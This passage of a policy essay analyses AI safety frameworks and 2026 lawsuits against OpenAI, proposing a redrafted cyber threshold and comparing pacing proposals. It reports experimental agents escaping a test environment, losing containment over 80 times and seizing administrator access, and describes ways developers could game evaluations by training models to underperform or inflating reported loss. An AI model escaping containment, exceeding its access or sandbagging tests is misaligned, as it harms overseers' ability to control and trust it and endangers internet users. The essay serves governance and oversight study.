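Several states responded to the breach before California sued. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states, including Alabama, that demanded transparency from the company. Gizmodo reports that the top prosecutors of states including Florida, Texas and Utah wanted OpenAI to stop the kind of tests that led to the breach until it showed that it could run them in a controlled way.

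California Attorney General Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the subpoena at the end of that month and said the office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

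The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, the state's general law on business practices. It also cites a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. It does not cite SB 53, but the state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because a practice that breaks another law can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

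The state has practical reasons to rely first on laws other than SB 53. The breach did not meet SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, and OpenAI's compliance framework covers internal use in only some cases. Under public nuisance and unfair competition law, Bonta can challenge how OpenAI tested its models without first showing that a particular framework required it to test them differently.

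Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public mainly by saying that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in secure environments, and had appropriate safeguards throughout development. According to the complaint, OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment, and kept experimenting despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The nuisance claim concerns the danger that such testing creates for anyone with an internet-connected computer.

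These opening allegations do not mention the High or Critical thresholds. They describe abilities close to those in the Critical cyber threshold, such as finding new flaws and carrying out attacks without human direction. But the state argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and failed to contain them, which could be true whether or not the models had reached Critical. Bonta can compare a promise of constant monitoring with OpenAI's records, whereas a claim that the models had reached Critical would require the court to hear arguments about the meaning of words such as "many" and "hardened".

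The thresholds could still become relevant. If OpenAI argued that its safeguards matched the danger, the state could ask how the company had rated the unreleased model and why. Bonta might also use the *Preparedness Framework* as evidence of what OpenAI told the public. A court might then have to decide what the disputed clause on misalignment safeguards meant. That would give outsiders the independent interpretation they could not get in February. The parties could also settle before a judge rules on it.

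The investigation has already produced evidence that watchdogs could not have obtained. Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also describes an attack in which experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Even if many of the 80 incidents were minor, together they are much better evidence of what the models could do and how well OpenAI contained them than the single breach the public had been debating as a possible threshold crossing.

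Bonta says that even a subpoena has not gotten him what he needs. He accuses OpenAI of "stonewalling" by sending a small amount of public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes this. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes company spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that OpenAI has engaged "constructively" with the office and will continue to. Pusateri adds that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

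The comparison with other labs may matter to the nuisance claim, since a court could ask how much control over experimental models is reasonably possible, but it would not be a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held two tugboats unseaworthy for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. The comparison is an even weaker defense against the claim that OpenAI misled people. If a company promised constant oversight and did not provide it, the promise was misleading regardless of what other companies did.

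### What a court could order

The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. But the court could count misleading statements differently. In a 1973 case on door-to-door encyclopedia sales, brought under a similar law, California's Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people who heard the false pitch. By that method, the maximum penalty for misleading 100,000 people would be $250 million, although a judge may set a much lower amount per violation.

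A court order could matter more than the penalties. A judge could forbid OpenAI to run certain tests without live monitoring, or require it to isolate the test environment from the internet. A judge could also order abatement, which means removing the nuisance and can include paying for the work. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld an order requiring three companies to fund the removal of lead paint from older homes. A similar order might require OpenAI to pay for finding and repairing damage that its agents caused, if the state could show what that damage was.

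A badly drafted order could make the thresholds harder to apply. The complaint criticizes OpenAI for removing safeguards while it experiments with models. KQED reports that OpenAI says it switched off the filters in the July test to measure accurately how well the models could hack. To find out whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, a company has to test a model that rarely refuses. An order requiring filters to stay on during every test could hide the ability that the threshold is meant to detect, but an order to contain the model securely would not.

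The case also shows how slowly this route works. Bonta sued about four months after the breach. By then OpenAI had released Astra, and the system card for GPT-6.2 is dated the day after the suit. A ruling could affect how OpenAI tests later models, but it will come too late to change the decisions that prompted the case.

### Suits that do not start from the thresholds

Four days before California sued, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups argue that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing harm and no reliable way to control their systems. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*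 that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

They rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is a good way for outsiders to argue without access to secret test results. But a company can admit that a technology is dangerous and still take reasonable precautions, so the admissions do not prove that any particular release was unlawful.

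The groups also need standing to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property through the practice they challenge. An organization can sometimes meet this test if it diverted resources to respond to the practice. A person who only faces a higher risk of a future attack would struggle to meet it. Under public nuisance law, a private person can similarly sue only over a harm that is special to them. Hugging Face could probably meet that condition, but others on the internet could not.

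The nonprofits' case may do more to test whether frontier development should continue at all than to help someone challenge a specific determination. If the nonprofits won everything they asked for, development would stop both above and below the companies' thresholds, so the thresholds would hardly matter. The court might also reject their claims without ever considering whether any company had followed its framework.

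Other suits against OpenAI concern its consumer products. Florida's June case has ten counts, including negligence, deception and public nuisance, with possible penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Eight more states sued separately on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of these claims resemble those states had recently settled with Meta. Such cases can make a developer more careful, but they are little help to someone who thinks a model has crossed a biological or cyber threshold.

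### Secrecy as a barrier to challenge

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence from people who want to challenge their decisions. Details of an attack on an unpatched browser could help criminals, and a laboratory protocol could help someone make a weapon. A company can often publish the details of a software flaw once the maker has fixed it and users have updated, but a dangerous protocol stays dangerous, so outsiders need a vetted reader to examine it for them.

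Trade secrets can justify limiting who sees the evidence, but they rarely justify withholding it from all outsiders. Courts routinely handle this problem with protective orders, which let the opposing side's lawyers and experts read confidential documents but forbid them to share what they read. Anthropic has accepted part of this principle by giving METR evidence that it withheld from the public. METR could then check Anthropic's reasoning without revealing to rivals how the company had sped up its research.

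A reviewer who has to keep secrets cannot fully replace public scrutiny. British courts use security-cleared lawyers called special advocates to challenge secret evidence on behalf of someone who is not allowed to see it. The advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that person after reading the evidence, so an innocent explanation for a document may go unmentioned. Similarly, a reviewer cleared to see an AI developer's secret evidence may be unable to consult the best critic of a claim, such as a virologist when the claim is about viruses.

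Readers would have more reason to trust a redacted document if an independent reviewer could order passages restored, or at least publish a warning when the missing text changes the argument. When an American agency withholds records under the Freedom of Information Act, a court can require it to list what it withheld and why, and a judge can read the documents and order their release. Anthropic's notes on its redactions resemble that list, but the company makes the final decision about what to redact.

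The shortage of competent reviewers is harder to solve. Of the 18 people who wrote or advised on the guide by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI, and one at the California office that receives incident reports. These jobs aren't evidence of bias, but they show how small the field is. A rule that excluded everyone with a past or likely future connection to a developer might leave too few people who understand the tests.

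Reviewers also depend on developers for access, which could discourage them from publishing harsh findings. METR criticized the February report in some detail, and Anthropic still gave it access to confidential evidence later in the year, which is mildly reassuring. Requiring someone other than the developer to approve the reviewers, as the Trust now does at Anthropic, gives better protection than relying on the developer's goodwill.

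Confidential review can also happen early enough to affect a release, as SecureBio's testing did. A reviewer with similar access to the evidence behind a determination could object while the company still had time to change it. At present, though, the developer decides whether an objection delays the launch.

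## Drafting a threshold that outsiders can rely on and challenge

Several of the 2026 disputes would have been easier to settle if the developer had drafted its threshold differently. Six drafting choices matter most, and each has a drawback.

### Six choices and their costs

A company can state in its framework, in advance, what it will do when tests neither show that a model has crossed a threshold nor rule it out. A written default would have kept OpenAI from treating doubt about hacking and doubt about autonomy differently in February. A cautious default also gives the company a reason to pay for better tests. The drawback is that as AI improves, tests can show fewer and fewer models to be below the threshold. A company could then make a safety case, a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling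 Arguments*, 2026). But this brings back the open-ended judgment that the default was meant to limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a promise to write a viable safety case is easier to game than a concrete metric (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

The company can also specify the safeguards for the next tier before any model reaches it, so that experts can criticize them while nobody yet knows what a delay would cost. The company may pick controls that turn out to be useless or impossible to implement, but it can at least start with a rough version. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are still behind the leaders', already has a section on hazardous capability thresholds, although many of its details are placeholders.

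A published interpretation procedure would let outsiders ask what a clause means before anything depends on the answer, much as taxpayers can ask a tax authority for a ruling. If someone had asked OpenAI in 2025 whether its misalignment safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, the February dispute might have been avoided. However, answering takes staff time, and some people would ask to find loopholes.

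Requiring a company to announce policy changes in advance, and barring changes for a model already under assessment, addresses the suspicion that it moved a threshold to suit a particular model. But this rule could also force a company to keep using a test that it discovers partway through an assessment it can no longer trust, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench. The rule should therefore let the company replace a test but not loosen the threshold. It must also apply model by model, because a large developer is nearly always assessing some model and could otherwise never change its policy.

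Letting someone other than the developer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But outsiders know the model less well, there are few of them, and they may be too cautious, since nobody blames a reviewer for the benefits lost when a model isn't released. A reasonable compromise is to let the company declare on its own that a model has crossed the threshold, but require outsiders to decide that a model is below it. Reviewers would then spend their time on the finding the company has a reason to want.

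An expiry date forces the company to review a threshold before it becomes obsolete. A 12-month limit on OpenAI's 2025 framework would have required a review by April 2026, almost four months before the company first used the Critical threshold. But a company could get rid of a demanding rule by letting it expire. The old text should therefore stay in force until the company replaces it, and the company should face a consequence for missing the date.

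### The top cyber tier, redrafted

The version below applies these choices to Tier 3 of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which depends on exploits in "many" hardened critical systems or on "novel" attacks. Numbers marked † are invented for illustration. Choosing real ones would take security experts and a lot of testing.

1. The purpose of this tier is to prevent severe harm from attacks on software that large numbers of people depend on, whether a person or the model itself starts the attack.
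2. A model, released or not, is in Tier 3 if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it after setup: (a) with $10,000† of computing per system, find an unreported flaw and use it to take full control of at least 20%† of the systems on a register of hardened critical software, or (b) given only a goal, break into a company network that professional defenders are monitoring, at least once in 10† trials or at all outside a test.
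3. An outside body keeps the register. It lists current versions with their standard protections switched on, and counts products built on the same code as one system.
4. Reviewers test the model on 40† systems drawn at random from the register. Unless the result rules out a success rate of 20%† or more with 95%† confidence, the developer treats the model as being in Tier 3.
5. The developer keeps a Tier 3 model in an isolated environment and does not release it or train it to be more capable. It may go on testing the model and training it to be safer. These limits end when the reviewers confirm that the safeguards in the published annex work.
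6. The developer may decide alone that a model is in Tier 3. Only three† reviewers whom it did not choose may decide that a model is below Tier 3. They publish their reasons, accept objections from anyone for 14† days, and answer the serious ones before any release.
7. Anyone may ask the reviewers what a term means. They publish an answer within 30† days, and until then the developer follows the stricter reading.
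8. The developer gives 60† days' notice before loosening this tier, and the looser text never applies to a model whose testing has begun. It may tighten the tier at once.
9. The developer publishes the threshold and safeguards for Tier 4 before it releases any Tier 3 model.
10. This tier expires after 12† months. Until the developer publishes a replacement, the old text stays in force and the developer may not release a more capable model.

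The words "released or not" in the second clause are a substantive change, because OpenAI's current document covers internal use in only some cases. The computing budget replaces the ambiguous word "can" and lets the model try as often as an attacker with the same money could.

A score of 3 or fewer out of 40 random systems meets the burden of proof, because a model that could take over exactly 20% of the register would score that low only about 2.8% of the time. Such a score is therefore good evidence that the model's true rate is below 20%. A score of 4 is too high, because the same model would score 4 or fewer about 7.6% of the time, which is above the 5% that the clause allows.

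| Systems taken over, out of 40 | What the result shows | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | The true rate is below 20% | Applies the safeguards for the tier below, once the reviewers agree |
| 4 to 12 | Neither | Treats the model as being in Tier 3 |
| 13 or more | The true rate is above 20% | Treats the model as being in Tier 3 |

In August, OpenAI's experts used Astra to break into both of the systems they tried. Under the redraft, that result would not have ruled out Tier 3, so OpenAI would have had to restrict Astra without first working out what "many" means. The unreleased model would probably have been placed in Tier 3 too, because in July it broke into a real company that detected the intrusion.

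### Attacking the redraft

A developer could game the clause by training a model to do badly on the kinds of software in the register. Random selection helps only a little if the whole register is public. Keeping part of it secret would be better, but then outsiders could not check whether those systems are "hardened". The developer could also use its own model to find and report flaws in registered software before the test, leaving fewer to discover. That would make the registered systems safer, but similar software elsewhere would still be vulnerable.

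No fixed test removes this problem. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) proposes governing through inquiry instead of relying on benchmarks. Under that approach, the reviewers should be able to investigate a suspiciously low score. This would give them some of the discretion that the redraft takes from the developer, but unlike the developer, they do not profit from a launch.

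The numbers would also become outdated. If computing prices halve every year, $10,000 will buy eight times as much computing after three years, so weaker models will cross the threshold. But defenders will also use AI to fix their software, so a given model will take over fewer systems. Both effects partly reflect the real danger, because attackers also benefit from cheaper computing and suffer from better defenses. But a score from 2027 would not be comparable with one from 2026, so an outsider could not tell from the scores alone whether models had become more dangerous.

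If the reviewers published the results for each system, criminals would know where to look for weaknesses. The reviewers could instead publish only the total and give the details to the software's makers. An attacker would learn little from a total such as 14 out of 40, but the public would have to trust the reviewers' count. A hostile state could also use the total to identify which company's model is worth stealing, which is one reason to put the security measures in place before the announcement.

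The redraft's main weakness is false alarms. A model that can take over 10% of the register, half the threshold, would score 4 or more in about 58% of tests, and the developer would have to treat it as being in Tier 3. A model with a rate of 5% would have about a 14% chance of scoring that high. Doubling the test to 80 systems would cut the false-alarm rate for the 10% model to about 28%, but it would double the computing budget from $400,000 to $800,000, and someone would have to set up another 40 systems. A large developer could easily afford this. A small one might not be able to, but it could run cheap preliminary tests first and pay for the full panel only if those raised concern.

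Critics could fairly object that a model's ability to break software does not make it harmful if only defenders can use it. The redraft addresses this through the safeguards, so a company could release such a model to vetted customers once the reviewers had confirmed that access was secure. But the review would delay the defenders, and criminals might get a comparable model elsewhere in the meantime.

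A private company could also adopt the whole clause and later abandon it. The notice period would make that visible and the freeze would protect the current assessment, but only a law or a contract with the reviewers could force the company to keep following the clause.

### Stating how much risk is too much

A redraft like this makes a threshold easier to apply but does not show that it is set at the right level. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses stating the acceptable risk directly. For example, a company might promise that its model will not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

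A capability threshold doesn't show how much risk the developer is willing to accept. If Anthropic and OpenAI both stated that risk as a number, outsiders could see whether their very different thresholds for AI research reflect a disagreement about how dangerous fast progress is or about how much danger is tolerable.

AI risk is hard to measure. Aviation regulators can ask that catastrophic failures happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours because engineers have decades of records on how parts fail. An estimate of AI risk might multiply the number of capable attackers, the chance that each one tries and the chance that the defenses fail. If analysts know each of these only to within a factor of 3, the product could be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times too high or too low. A developer and its critic could then both use reasonable figures and still disagree about whether a model had crossed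 a risk threshold.

Koessler and her coauthors therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. This seems right. In the redrafted clause, the company would publish the risk level behind its choice of 20% rather than 10% or 40%. Critics could then challenge the reasoning, and the company would have to explain itself if it changed one number but not the other. Koessler and her coauthors also argue that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears it.

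### Grading the frameworks

Another approach is to leave the drafting to companies and grade what they write. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Jide Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, proposes seven criteria, made more concrete by 21 indicators. Graders mark a framework from A to F on credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. Credibility is whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and empowerment is whether the people responsible for carrying it out have the resources and authority to do so.

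The rubric covers things the eight questions miss. For example, it would penalize a clear and stable threshold if the team responsible for it had no budget.

The grades depend on evaluative words, so two informed graders may disagree about whether a framework deserves a B or a D. The paper suggests surveys, audits and Delphi studies, in which experts give their answers, read one another's reasons and then revise. A Delphi study may bring the graders closer to agreement, but they could learn what the company is doing in private only through an audit, which would require the company to give auditors access.

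Grades would probably do most to encourage easy improvements to a framework, such as publishing definitions or explaining changes. A company is unlikely to give up control over its determinations for a better grade unless customers, insurers or investors care about the grade. Graders also usually work too slowly to affect a release, so someone who disputes a determination can quote the graders' argument but won't get a decision on the dispute.

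### Thresholds from a regulator or standards body

Under California's proposed state baselines, a public body rather than developers would write at least some thresholds. A public body has no model to launch, and it can consult the people who bear the risk before it sets a threshold. It can also apply the same text to every developer, so developers could no longer use a rival's different wording as an excuse.

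In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, OpenAI calls for national and international standards for frontier AI, with common measurements and incident reporting. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, however, OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would codify state laws including those of California, New York and Illinois. Developers nationwide would then still write most of their own thresholds.

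Amodei wants government to have a stronger role and outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), summarizing an Axios report, adds that Amodei suggested letting the government block training runs or releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

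Sacks's objection applies more to some designs than others. Requiring every developer to buy a costly license would protect the leaders from competition, but a capability threshold mainly burdens whoever has the most capable model, so it would affect the leaders first. The leaders could still influence the test procedures, since they employ many of the people who know how to write them, and they might favor tests that suit their own methods. A standards body that relies on industry volunteers is especially exposed to this influence.

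Public bodies also tend to change their rules slowly, as the United States did with its limits on supercomputer exports. A legislature could avoid part of this problem by setting the acceptable level of risk itself and letting an expert agency revise the tests every year. But even if the state writes the threshold, the company keeps much of its discretion when it still runs the tests and decides what they mean, with no independent judge.

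### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he hoped developers would voluntarily slow down until they had shared safety standards. On November 22, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed a way to measure progress for that purpose.

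Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity, also called loss, is −(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n, and a lower value is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) includes figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token was about 37% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for the last model.

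Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes their second principle, that passing successive thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". He thinks this amounts to having no limits.

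A shared limit is attractive mainly because it could replace competitor clauses, since a developer has less to fear from stopping if its rivals stop at the same point. A limit based on perplexity would also capture gains from more efficient training, which a limit on computing power would miss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling perplexity a natural metric for such limits.

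Comparing companies is difficult, however. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures its models on its own internal source code, which it can hardly give to competitors. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the perplexity score. A neutral organization could solve much of this by testing models on a secret collection of text and calculating the loss per character, but it would need access to every developer's unreleased models.

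Anthropic replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss reflects only pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures:

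| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026) makes a similar comparison between GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Even without reinforcement learning, how well a model predicts text is an imperfect guide to its ability, because a model can lower its perplexity by being more confident without being right more often. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity.

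Kaplan also objects that a limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning. He considers that riskier, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. His other objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is. Suppose the limit is 0.72 and a model's true loss is 0.70, so the company should have stopped training. If the company trains the model to give one harmless token in every 500 a probability of about two in a billion, each such token adds about 20 to the total loss. The average rises by 20/500 = 0.04, so the reported loss becomes 0.74, and the model is as useful as before. Inspectors could catch this crude trick by looking at the individual tokens, but subtler ones would be harder to find.

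Pachocki acknowledges several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing labs and progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues conclude that even a simple perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing development, and could be part of a better system. Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would cover far more of the danger but bring back the measurement disputes that perplexity was supposed to avoid.

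The monitoring milestone leaves a bigger gap than the metric does. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has specified neither the first limit nor the evidence that would let a company pass it. Nobody has agreed on who would judge that evidence either. A company could stop at the right limit and then resume because it judged for itself that monitoring had improved enough.

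Anthropic has made one narrower promise that avoids this problem because it has a fixed end date. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. This is much clearer than most thresholds, although Anthropic decides which models "advance" the frontier. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. Amodei proposes a legal pause of 60 to 90 days, so the company presumably also regards 14 days as a small start.

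The table compares the proposals with the eight questions, counting only what each would do by itself.

| Proposal | Would improve | Leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Redrafted cyber tier | Agreement between readers (2), the consequence (3), stability (4), reasons (6), the decider (7), and evidence and a hearing (8) | Whether a company that breaks or abandons it faces a remedy (5, 8) |
| Explicit risk thresholds | The reasons for a threshold (6) | Agreement between readers (2), the decider (7), a hearing (8) |
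| Grading rubrics | Publication (1), the consequence (3), reasons (6), if companies care about their grades | Whether the company follows its text (5), the decider (7), a remedy (8) |
| Thresholds set by a public body | Stability (4) and equal treatment of developers (6) | The decider (7) and a hearing (8), unless the law also provides them |
| Shared perplexity limits | Agreement on whether a model has reached the limit (2), if companies measure it the same way | What ends the halt (3), compliance (5), the decider (7), a hearing (8) |
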